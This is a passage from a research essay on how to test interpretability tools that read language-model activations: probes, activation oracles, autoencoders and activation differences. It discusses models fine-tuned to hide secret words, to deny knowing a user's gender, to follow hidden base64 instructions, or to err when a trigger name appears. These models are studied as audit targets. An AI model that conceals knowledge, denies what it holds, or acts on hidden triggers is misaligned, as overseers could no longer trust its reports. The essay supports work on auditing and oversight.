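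These tests therefore lack a comparison between instructions that the target follows and instructions that it ignores. A tester could take prompts with several instructions each, determine which ones affected the response, and compute coverage separately for the two kinds. An explainer that recovers the prompt should list both kinds about equally often, while one that reports what is steering the target should list only the followed instructions. The formula for $S$ also applies here. If the target ignores one instruction in five, an explainer that repeats the whole prompt will be correct for 80% of the instructions.

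It can be hard to tell whether the target ignored an instruction or tried to follow it and failed. Suppose a prompt asks for three paragraphs without commas, and the response has three paragraphs and plenty of commas. If the target tried to avoid commas, the rule was part of its latent state even though the response broke it. Running the same prompt many times with and without the rule would help separate the two cases. If the rule makes no difference to the number of commas, there is little reason to think it was steering the response. A text-only baseline for this test should receive both the prompt and the response. Otherwise an explainer could get credit for noticing a violation that is visible in the response.

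PRISM would probably do badly on such a test, partly because of how it was trained. Its training lists contain every explicit instruction in the prompt, whether or not the target followed it, so an explainer would have lost reward for leaving out the ignored ones. To train a monitor that reports what is steering the target, developers would have to remove the ignored instructions from the training lists too.

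## Specifying a mismatch case and checking that it is one

The test of PRISM did not establish which instructions the target was following. A tester who builds a mismatch case has to determine what the target is doing before the explainer receives any activations. A usable case meets six conditions, each with its own check.

- The prompt implies an answer A. Readers who see only the prompt should give A.
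- The target's latent state calls for a different answer, B. The evidence can be the target's behaviour on edited prompts, a simple classifier trained on its activations, or an intervention that changes its output. It can't be the explainer.
- The state is present at the layer and token position that the explainer will read. The classifier or the intervention should work at that exact place.
- Nobody could guess B from the text that the explainer might recover. A capable model that receives all of this text should fail to give B.
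- The explainer does not already know B. It should fail to give B when it runs without activations.
- A matched twin exists. The same verification, run on the twin, should come out as A.

### Evidence that the target is in the state

Behaviour on edited prompts is the easiest evidence to collect. If a feature of the prompt drives the target's output, changing the feature should change the output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. One hypothesis was that the parameter names had caused the error. The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b.

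Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it moves the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moves the rate by at most 15. These margins are sensible because, with 30 responses on each side, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 25 points. The researchers also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift with any small rewording, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna.

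The label also has to describe the model, not only the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again, and they attributed the error to the mark only if the answer changed. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar transcripts but asked whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone who recovers the transcript can answer without knowing whether the square swayed the model.

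Edited prompts show what the output depends on, but not where in the model the relevant information is. A probe, which is a classifier trained on activations, can help locate it. It is usually little more than a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, fitted on labelled examples to predict whether the state is A or B. Its accuracy is informative only on examples it was not fitted on. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a target had changed its answer to please the user. The probe reached an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, but they measured this on its training data and warn that it may reflect memorization.

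Held-out examples may not be enough either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned target models to keep a secret word and trained probes to identify it. The probes were almost perfect, even on prompts unrelated to the secret. But the training and test data both included examples from the same fine-tuned targets, so a probe could succeed by recognising the target rather than the word. Holding out whole fine-tuned targets fixes this.

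Bersia and Gaintseva also used a check that requires no fitting. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same kind of prompt, then used the target's output layer to turn this average into a ranking of words. The secret word ranked high when the target was giving hints. For targets trained to refuse, its rank was close to chance in some of the refusal and off-topic settings. A tester should therefore verify the state on the same kind of prompt that the test will use.

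### Presence at the inspected place, and use

If the edited prompts show that the target follows a hidden rule but the explainer doesn't report it, the explainer may be poor, or the tester may have given it an activation that did not contain the rule. The tester can distinguish these explanations only by checking for the rule at the same layer and position as that activation.

The choice of layer and token position makes a large difference. Bazzani and Mossing trained a natural language autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to target models with secret words. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", its descriptions revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, although it had never been trained on early layers. The descriptions also mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. By contrast,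 when the target was inventing a false record, activations throughout the invented passage were about equally informative.

Some states may be too spread out for a single activation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked an activation oracle why a reasoning model was about to abandon its line of thought (*Building Better Activation Oracles*). The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it read the last 50. Their oracles also did best when reading from a layer about 62% of the way through the model. These are all explainer scores, so they depend both on where the state is and on where the tool reads well. A tester should choose the layer and position with a probe or an intervention, because choosing the place where the explainer scores best on the test items would inflate its result.

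Even a probe that works perfectly at the right place only shows that the information is there, and the target may not use it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut, a type of model that does its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had decoded these vectors on a graph puzzle and found what looked like a search, with several candidate routes narrowing to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposed to produce the search. When they removed the vectors altogether, Coconut's accuracy on the puzzle went from 98.0% to 97.8%. The vectors did matter on arithmetic problems, where removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

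Interventions give the best evidence that a model uses the information in its activations. The usual method is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the common version, described in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the experimenter runs the model on a clean input that it gets right and a corrupted input that it gets wrong, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the model now answers correctly, that activation carried information it needed. The version in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) fits a mismatch case better. The experimenter chooses two inputs that put the model in different latent states, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checks which state the output follows.

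Interventions such as patching can also be hard to interpret. In one variant of that experiment, the patched model sometimes behaved as if it were in a third state that neither input had produced, presumably because the mixture of activations was unlike anything from its training. If removing a state doesn't change the output, the model may not have used that state, or it may have a second way to reach the same answer. I would want both an edited-prompt experiment and an intervention before calling a case verified, and I would use a probe to help find where in the model to read the state.

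### Ruling out a good guess

The fourth check depends on how much text the tester gives to the text-only reader. Jakkli and colleagues tested this with reasoning models that were about to backtrack. A language model that saw only the tokens whose activations went to the oracle identified the reason in 0 of 181 cases. When it also saw the user's prompt, it identified the reason in 51. Attention can carry information from the prompt into those activations, so the comparison is fair only if the reader sees the prompt too. The reader should get all the text before the inspected position, plus the inspected words.

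The result of a text-only check also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that Qwen3-8B represents but can't report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen about three such attributes in 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, Qwen did better with the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than with the text, which suggests that the attributes were latent knowledge for Qwen. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An explainer could therefore succeed without finding any latent knowledge, by recovering the text and interpreting it better than Qwen does. The text-only reader should be the strongest model available, not a copy of the target.

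Planted facts can be guessable too. In PersonaQA, Li and colleagues' dataset of invented people, each person's attributes at first matched the associations of their name. A model given no activations named the right country 36% of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, it was right 2% of the time.

To check whether the explainer can answer from its own knowledge, the tester asks it the same question with no activations inserted, or with activations from an unrelated text. When Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about politically censored topics, the oracle detected censorship at least as often without activations as with them. Questions like these can't be used with that explainer, though they might work with one built from a different model.

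The matched twin should differ from the mismatch case in the latent state and as little else as possible. Similar wording is not enough. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, pair sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge has to answer "Who lent the book?" from an explanation of one sentence's activation, and then from an explanation of the other's. They score

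$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for the matched sentence, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is that sentence's explanation, and $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the explanation of the near-copy. An explanation that only mentions a lent book scores zero. This is a good way to penalise vagueness, but an explainer that recovered each sentence word for word would do very well. For a mismatch test, the twin has to keep the text fixed, or at least the part of it that the explainer is inspecting.

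### Two principles for writing questions

A case can meet all these conditions and still fail because the question is badly chosen. Bauer and colleagues propose two principles for questions in training data, which the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls *solvability* and *targetedness*. A question is solvable if the activations contain enough information to answer it, and targeted if an explainer can't answer it by text inversion. Both principles apply equally well to test items.

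In their view, LatentQA does poorly on both criteria. Its questions are about details of long prompts. A later activation may not retain those details, so training on the questions can reward guessing.

In the replacement that Bauer and colleagues built, the explainer receives activations from only the first part (the prefix) of the target's own chain of thought and answers a question about the second part (the suffix). For example, the prefix might end just after the target has written down two equations, and in the suffix the target solves them by substitution. The question might be "Which method will the model use?", and the suffix supplies the answer. If the target had already selected substitution by the end of the prefix, the prefix activations may show this even though the text does not. Using the target's own chain of thought helps with solvability because the target itself produced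 the suffix, whereas it might have had no basis for predicting how someone else's text continues.

Splitting the text this way doesn't guarantee that a question is solvable. The target's method may not be determined by the end of the prefix, so the suffix may partly reflect the randomness of sampling. A tester can check this by generating 30 new continuations from the same prefix. The question is probably solvable if 28 of them use substitution, but it isn't if only half do. To check targetedness, the tester can give the prefix to a strong text-only reader.

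Passing one of these checks makes it harder to pass the other. The target computes its activations from the prefix using its own weights, so a reader with the same weights and prefix has access to the same information. Any question about an unmodified target can therefore be answered from the text in principle, though it may be hard for a particular reader. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this as strong evidence, but it is the result one would expect. Changing the target's weights avoids the problem, because a reader with only the original weights can then no longer determine the state from the text.

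### An invented example: the cheapest flight

In this invented example, the target is a travel assistant whose prompt lists four flights and ends, "Choose the cheapest flight. Reply with its letter only." A tester fine-tunes one copy of the model to choose Calder Air regardless of price. Calder Air appears once in every training list, equally often at each letter and at each price rank, so neither the letter nor the price predicts the trained reply. The tester trains a control copy on the same lists for the same number of steps, but to choose the cheapest flight.

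One test item is this list:

| Letter | Airline | Departure | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Norvane | 06:50 | €184 |
| B | Calder Air | 09:15 | €129 |
| C | Tesmar | 13:40 | €211 |
| D | Ostrel | 18:05 | €156 |

Calder Air is also the cheapest, so both copies reply "B", as the original model would. The tester chooses such items on purpose, so that all the text suggests the model chose by price. If Calder Air cost €211 and the target still chose it, an explainer that recovered the prompt and the reply could see that the model had not picked the cheapest flight, and could then guess the airline rule.

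The tester can't identify the model's criterion from the original item alone, so they check it on two edited versions. One swaps the prices of flights B and D, and the other swaps their airline names. Everything else stays the same.

| If the target chooses by | Original list | Prices of B and D swapped | Names of B and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | B | D | B |
| Calder Air | B | B | D |
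| Letter or departure time | B | B | B |

The price swap alone would not be enough, because a target that always replies "B" or favours 09:15 departures would pass as one that favours Calder Air. The tester should also repeat both swaps with flight C, in case the target favours Calder Air only when the price difference is small. A reasonable rule is to run each version 30 times and keep the item if, on every version, the Calder copy gives the airline answer at least 27 times and the control gives the price answer at least 27 times.

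These swaps don't show that the Calder copy has stopped comparing prices. The original model compared them, and fine-tuning may have left the comparison in place but stopped it from determining the reply. An explainer that reported a price comparison would then be describing something the model computes but doesn't use. To test which information the copy uses, the tester returns to the original list and, at one layer, exchanges the activations over the words "Calder Air" and "Ostrel", leaving those over the prices alone. If the Calder copy now replies "D" and the control still replies "B", airline information at that layer is driving the Calder copy's choice. Exchanging the activations over the two prices instead should change the control's reply to "D" and leave the Calder copy's at "B". It is best to start with early layers, because attention later copies the names to other positions.

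The tester must also choose where the explainer will read. The last token before the reply is an obvious choice, but the activation there may carry only the letter "B" rather than the criterion behind it. To check, the tester fine-tunes more copies with other favourite airlines, along with more controls, and trains a probe to distinguish copies that choose by airline from those that choose by price. The probe should also be accurate on copies left out of its training. If it fails at every layer, the tester should look for the criterion at another position, such as the airline names.

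The explainer is asked, "Which feature of the flights decides the model's choice?" Asking which flight the model is choosing would not help, because both copies choose the same one. An answer like "the Calder Air flight at €129" fits either criterion, so the scoring needs a rule for it. A strong text-only reader that gets the prompt, the reply and the question should answer "price". Each prompt contains only one list, because a reader who saw Calder Air win twenty times might suspect a preference. The explainer should have trained only on the original model, and it should not name the airline as the deciding feature when it runs without activations. The airlines are made up so that they have no reputation to guess from, and the favourite varies between copies so that no single guess is always right. The matched twin is the control copy, run on the same list.

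### What each construction rules out

Besides fine-tuning, a tester can make the latent state differ from the stated task by keeping the inspected words and changing the text before them. This rules out an explanation based on nearby words, since they are identical in both twins. But the prompts differ, so an explainer that recovers the whole prompt can still give the right answer for each.

A tester can also alter the activations directly while the target runs. Bazzani and Mossing did this by adding vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12. The text stays the same and the tester knows exactly what was added, but an inserted vector may not resemble any state the target would reach by itself. Finally, a tester can look for cases where an unmodified model departs from its task. These cases are the most realistic, but they rule out the fewest rival sources, and the tester has to establish the latent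 state afterward.

| Construction | Nearby words | Whole prompt | Target's reply | Explainer's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights, same prompt | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if both targets reply alike | Ruled out if the planted content is new to the explainer and varies between targets |
| Changed earlier text, same inspected words | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Ruled out if the replies match up to the inspected words | Ruled out alone, but not combined with a recovered prompt |
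| Altered activations, same text | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if the alteration leaves the reply unchanged | Ruled out if the tester picks the inserted concept at random |
| The model's own departures | Ruled out only if a text-only reader fails | Ruled out only if a reader of the full prompt fails | Often not ruled out, because the departure may be visible | Not ruled out if the explainer comes from the same model |

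## Changing the model while keeping the prompt

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on biographies of invented people, including a French man named Mohammad Aziz. The tester then gives the model the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asks an explainer which country this person comes from. Someone who saw only the prompt would guess Pakistan, so the answer "France" would be good evidence that the explainer had read something from the model's activations. Testers can easily produce many such cases by fine-tuning, because they choose what the model learns and can leave the prompt unchanged.

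These experiments have given conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that explainers almost never reported what the target model had learned. Karvonen and colleagues, in the activation-oracle paper, report recovering trained-in biographies, secret words and signs of harmful training. Much of the disagreement depends on what each team trained into the target.

### Making the target and checking it

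To plant facts, a tester usually has another language model write many varied texts that state them, then trains the target model to predict those texts token by token. For their PersonaQA dataset, Li and colleagues made up 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all.

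Training a target to keep a secret requires different data, because the target must learn the secret without learning to say it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made the first models for the secret-word game Taboo in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). For each of 20 words, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote conversations in which an assistant hints at the word without using it and a user guesses wrongly. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B on each set of conversations. Since the word never appears in the data, the target has to infer it from the hints.

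The tester then has to check that the training worked. After Li and colleagues trained their target on a set of invented people, it correctly completed sentences such as "x is from" for 86% of countries and 50% of board games, while the original model got none right. A target can also do well on one type of question and poorly on another. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA, and their targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50%.

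For the Taboo models, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the target had learned the word and kept it hidden. Simple requests for the word never worked, but a separate model that read only the hints named it 54.5% of the time, so the targets had clearly learned it. Reading the hints worked better than the *logit lens*, a simple tool that applies the target's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which words it makes most likely, which found the word 16.5% of the time. Because hints in the inspected text can give the word away, a test of explainers with these models should use prompts that produce no hints.

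All these checks show that the target's weights store the fact. But an explainer reads activations, which carry a stored fact only if the prompt has caused the model to retrieve it. The difference between storing and retrieving a fact is important for interpreting PersonaQA.

### PersonaQA in three versions

In the first version of PersonaQA, each person's attributes fit the usual associations of their name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and plays cricket. The second version shuffles the attributes among the people, so Aziz comes from France and his sport is skiing. In the third, the names and attributes are all invented. Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina, eats Braiseroast and plays Prismcourt.

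The test prompt is always "My name is" followed by the person's name. The explainer, trained on LatentQA, receives the activations over this prompt and completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for". The first three columns show how often the explainer gave the attribute that the target, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned. The last column shows how often the explainer gave the original attribute when the target had been trained on shuffled ones.

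| Attribute | Usual associations | Shuffled | Invented | Shuffled target, original attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The shuffled version shows that the explainer could not read countries from the target, though a tester who had run only the first version might have concluded that it could. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the explainer still answered as if he were Pakistani. The shuffled set is a mismatch case because the name suggests a particular wrong answer, and the explainer gave that answer for 94% of countries. Strangely, it scored only 72% when the target had learned the matching country. Li and colleagues don't explain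 the difference, but it is hard to reconcile with an explainer that reads the planted fact.

Patchscopes scored higher on two attributes in the shuffled set, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but most of this apparent success is what one would expect from repeated guessing among common sports and games. It again had one attempt for each layer of the answering model, and only one output had to be correct. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same number of attempts without any activations, it scored 0.19 on both attributes.

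Li and colleagues conclude that explainers rely too much on their own world knowledge. This is plausible for the shuffled set, but "Pakistan" may have come from the target instead. The target is also a language model that learned the usual associations of names before fine-tuning, and a few hundred biographies of one Mohammad Aziz wouldn't erase them. Its activations over the name might still encode a link to Pakistan. An explainer that reported this link would miss the planted fact, but it would be reading the target rather than relying on its own knowledge.

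The zeros on the invented set are hard to interpret because an explainer that reads ordinary content well could still fail there. To succeed, it would have to produce "Braiseroast", a word it has never encountered, from an activation pattern that exists only in the fine-tuned target. The shuffled set is the better test because all its answers are words the explainer already uses.

### Whether the fact was there to read

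A low score counts against the explainer only if the activations contained the answer. To check this, Li and colleagues built a larger invented dataset with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people. They trained the explainer's underlying model on the texts about 160 of them, so it would know the invented vocabulary, and then on LatentQA as before. They also fitted a probe for each attribute to the target's activation at the last token of the prompt, and tested the probes on the other 40 people.

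Li and colleagues also used the same kind of explainer on an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the invented people. The model contained no information about them for the explainer to read, so a faithful explainer should have scored zero.

| Attribute | Target's own recall | Probe | Explainer, target trained | Explainer, target not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
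| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The explainer averaged 0.24 when the target had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. This is strong evidence that the explainer's score does not measure what the target has learned, but it doesn't fully establish where the correct answers came from. An explainer that had learned the ten possible values and picked among them at random would score about 0.10, and it would do better if some values were more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the explainer reproduced facts about people in its own training data, which would account for the rest.

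The probe results make the explainer's failure less conclusive. If the inspected activation had clearly contained the facts, a classifier should have found them much more than 18 to 38% of the time. The explainer may have failed because the activation contained little of this information. The target's recall column also suggests this for countries, because the target itself recalled only a fifth of them.

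But the probes were weak too. They were trained on only 160 people, about 16 for each value of an attribute, while each activation had 4,096 numbers, and the fitting procedure ran for only five iterations. With 40 test people, a score of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Better probes might have found facts that these missed, so the low scores don't show that the activations lacked them.

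At least two explanations therefore fit the results. The target may have retrieved the person's favourite sport when it processed the name, and the explainer failed to report it. Or the target may have had the sport stored in its weights but not retrieved it, because nothing in "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" required it. The 97% recall for sports doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it came from prompts that asked about the sport.

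A tester could separate them by ending the prompt just before the fact is needed, as in "Thexyx Wyryx's favourite sport is". If the target model is about to write "Prismcourt", its late-layer activations at the last token must encode at least the start of that word. A reader who hasn't learned about these people still couldn't get the answer from the text. If the test also used ordinary words instead of invented ones, a failure on such a prompt would be hard to attribute to anything but the explainer.

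### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues reran the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 new people, the same kind of prompt, and explainers trained only on activations from the original models. On three open models, the full activation oracles named about 14% of attributes correctly. Most values belonged to only a few of the 100 people, so a random guess would be right roughly 3 to 5% of the time. An untrained explainer scored about 5%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the researchers trained that model and its oracle somewhat differently and can't say which difference explains the higher score.

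These scores are well above guessing, and shuffling removes the help that names would give, so the scores are decent evidence that some planted facts reach the activations and that oracles can sometimes report them. But the scores are also low, and an auditor who got one correct answer in seven could not tell which one it was. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

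Oracles did better on a later set of secret-keeping models from Cywiński's group. It contains three kinds of secret:

- Taboo models hide a single word. The target prompt demands the word, the target gives a harmless reply, and the oracle has to name the word. It succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best existing tool that reads activations.
- User-gender models have learned to treat the user as male or as female, and to deny having this information. The oracle gave the right gender 97% of the time. Half of all random guesses would also be right.
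- Side-constraint models receive an extra instruction in the prompt, written in the base64 encoding, and follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best activation-reading tool.

On two of the three tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that had no access to activations. The rival methods needed pipelines built by hand for each task, whereas the oracle answered one question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of that question for each task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

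The side-constraint models shouldn't count as a mismatch test, because their prompts contain the secret in base64, a standard text encoding that any capable reader with the full prompt could decode. An oracle that recovered the encoded string could in principle do the same. This contradicts Karvonen and colleagues' claim that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The claim does hold for the Taboo and gender models, because their secrets are only in the weights.

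The last auditing task concerned harmful tendencies. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned each of two base models separately on bad advice about finance, extreme sports and medicine, which produced six target models. They asked each target for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted the original model's activations from the target's over the first ten tokens. The oracle received this difference and described "what is happening in this text". A language model agent then used ten such descriptions to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

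The average grade was about 2, equal to that of an existing method. The rubric gives a 2 for naming the general topic, such as medicine, without noticing anything wrong with the advice. At this grade, then, the oracle helped to identify the topic of the fine-tuning but not that the fine-tuning was harmful. Karvonen and colleagues note that higher grades may have been unattainable, because five of the six targets behaved normally outside their topic. Still, all six had learned to give bad advice within their topic, so an explainer could in principle have reported that.

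### Why the results differ

Both papers test shuffled biographies, and their results there are closer than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues' trained explainer averaged between 3 and 4% on Llama, and the open-model oracles in Karvonen and colleagues' test averaged about 14%. The oracles' broader training probably explains part of this gap. On Qwen3-8B, an explainer trained only on LatentQA did poorly on both biographies and secret words, and adding classification and context prediction to its training improved it considerably. But the papers also use different targets and datasets, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training.

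The choice of task seems to matter more. A persona target stores 600 facts, and the explainer has to report the one that goes with a particular name and question. A Taboo target has one secret word, which is relevant to everything it learned in fine-tuning. A gender target has one of two possible secrets. If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in the same direction on every input, that shift could identify the secret word or the gender, but not Mohammad Aziz's favourite drink, because it would be the same for the other 99 people.

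When a user demands the secret word, the target has some reason to retrieve it, if only to avoid saying it, but the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz" gives the target no particular reason to retrieve a drink. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the persona facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations, citing the targets' near-chance accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

The high and low scores are compatible because oracles can often report a single thing that fine-tuning added to the whole model, but have much more trouble reporting one specific fact among hundreds. The ability to report a specific fact is more relevant to testing whether an explainer reads the target's current state.

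### Subtracting the original model

If the planted content is the difference between the fine-tuned target and the original, a tester can give the explainer just that difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this in their audit of bad advice. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied the approach in more detail. For a prompt $x$ and token position $p$, they compute

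$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{orig}})$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{orig}}$ are the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. Both models process the same text, so most of what they encode about it should cancel. This puts the matched twin inside the measurement, and leaves an explainer that works by text inversion with little to invert.

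Natural language autoencoders train only on whole activations, so they might not be able to describe such differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested them on word analogies. They added and subtracted activations in the pattern "king − man + woman" and checked whether the description of the result mentioned the expected word, here "queen". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions mentioned the expected word, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This suggests that the explainer responds sensibly to subtraction, at least for simple concepts.

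They then gave neutral prompts to Taboo versions of four models, with 20 secret words for each. The descriptions of the differences contained the secret word for most of these targets. The best positions were before the user's prompt, in the system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant.") and the formatting tokens around it. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so at these positions neither the user's request nor the target's reply could have supplied the word.

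A description could still contain a secret word by chance. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each target's secret word appeared in descriptions of the other targets. Most words appeared much more often in descriptions of their own target. "Book" was an exception, and "song" to a lesser extent, because they appeared in descriptions of nearly every target. Without this check, the "book" model would have looked like one of the clearest successes. Any secret-word test needs the same check, since some words are more common than others in an explainer's output.

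Further training improved the results for one of two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the autoencoder's reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. They trained on six secret words and a large set of analogies, and kept seven other secret words for the final test. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the target's own word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on the test words, while mentions of other targets' words mostly stayed below 2%. If the explainer had only learned to list more nouns, both figures would have risen. On Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

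Differences were less informative about bad advice. On Qwen2.5-7B, audits using the autoencoder's descriptions received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for a newly trained activation oracle and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the two models. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs no trained explainer, received the highest grade, 3.55. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with the style and genre of a supposed text ("Blog-style article tone"), and the agent reading them often mistook this recurring opening for the main finding.

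Subtraction is limited in practice because the auditor needs the model from before the fine-tuning. It also addresses a narrower question than monitoring does. Before the user has written anything, a Taboo model has no hint to give and no guess to reject. If the explainer can already read the secret word at that point, it is probably reporting something that fine-tuning added regardless of the input, rather than what the model is doing with a particular request.

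### Whether planted states are too easy

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They argue that training on a narrow subject leaves unusually strong marks in a model's activations, so any tool's success at reading these marks in fine-tuned models may not carry over to models that acquired a goal or habit in a more ordinary way.

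One study examined 33 fine-tuned models, including Taboo models, models with planted false facts and models trained on bad advice. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They decoded these averages into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Scaling up the average difference and adding it to the model's activations made the model produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

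Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a constant push towards finance helps with all of them, and the training data contains no text on other topics that would penalise it. When they removed this constant part from the activations, the models got worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which is consistent with this explanation.

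The results from secret words before the user's prompt fit the objection well, as does the contrast between Taboo and PersonaQA. A persona model is also narrowly trained, and it may well carry a strong, constant trace of biographies and favourite foods. But that trace can't show which food belongs to which person, and explainers do poorly on that question.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem is manageable. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes the trace, though in some cases the model then learns the intended content less well, and they can't rule out other artefacts. Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo and gender models whose training data was 90% general chat, and the oracle still got the scores given above. The best earlier activation-reading tool rarely found the Taboo words, so they were not easy for every tool to detect.

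But mixing may not remove the trace completely. The targets trained on bad advice had 50% chat data in their training mix, and the oracle's descriptions still pointed to the right topic from the first ten tokens of a request for a joke. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the agent could also question the models, and agents without any activations did only slightly worse. The secret-word results don't show whether mixing removes the trace either, because a trace too faint for the logit lens could still be strong enough for a trained oracle.

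The objection seems right about targets with a single planted theme. A correct answer about such a target shows that the explainer got information the text couldn't have supplied, but it is much weaker evidence that the explainer can follow what the target is doing from one prompt to the next. The objection is weak when the same target holds many planted facts and the explainer has to pick the right one.

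A quick check is to run the explainer on the fine-tuned target with an unrelated prompt. In the earlier flight example, the tester fine-tuned a copy of the target to choose Calder Air regardless of price. If the explainer also mentions Calder Air when the target is writing a soup recipe, its correct answer on the flight list could have come from a trace of the fine-tuning that is present whatever the prompt.

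### Habits that depend on the prompt

A stronger remedy is to train the model to have a habit that is active on only some prompts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), well before the current explainers existed. They fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise.

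The researchers wanted to know whether a model still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), the probes were trained only on prompts without Bob, then tested on whether they could find the correct answer on prompts with Bob. They usually succeeded, especially in the middle layers. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC (the measure called AUC above) between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

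Asking an explainer for the correct answer doesn't test the same thing as using a probe. A linear probe can't do arithmetic, so if it finds the right sum, the sum was in the activations in some form. But an explainer can recover the question from the activations and work out the sum itself, so it may seem to have uncovered the target's hidden knowledge when it has only answered the question.

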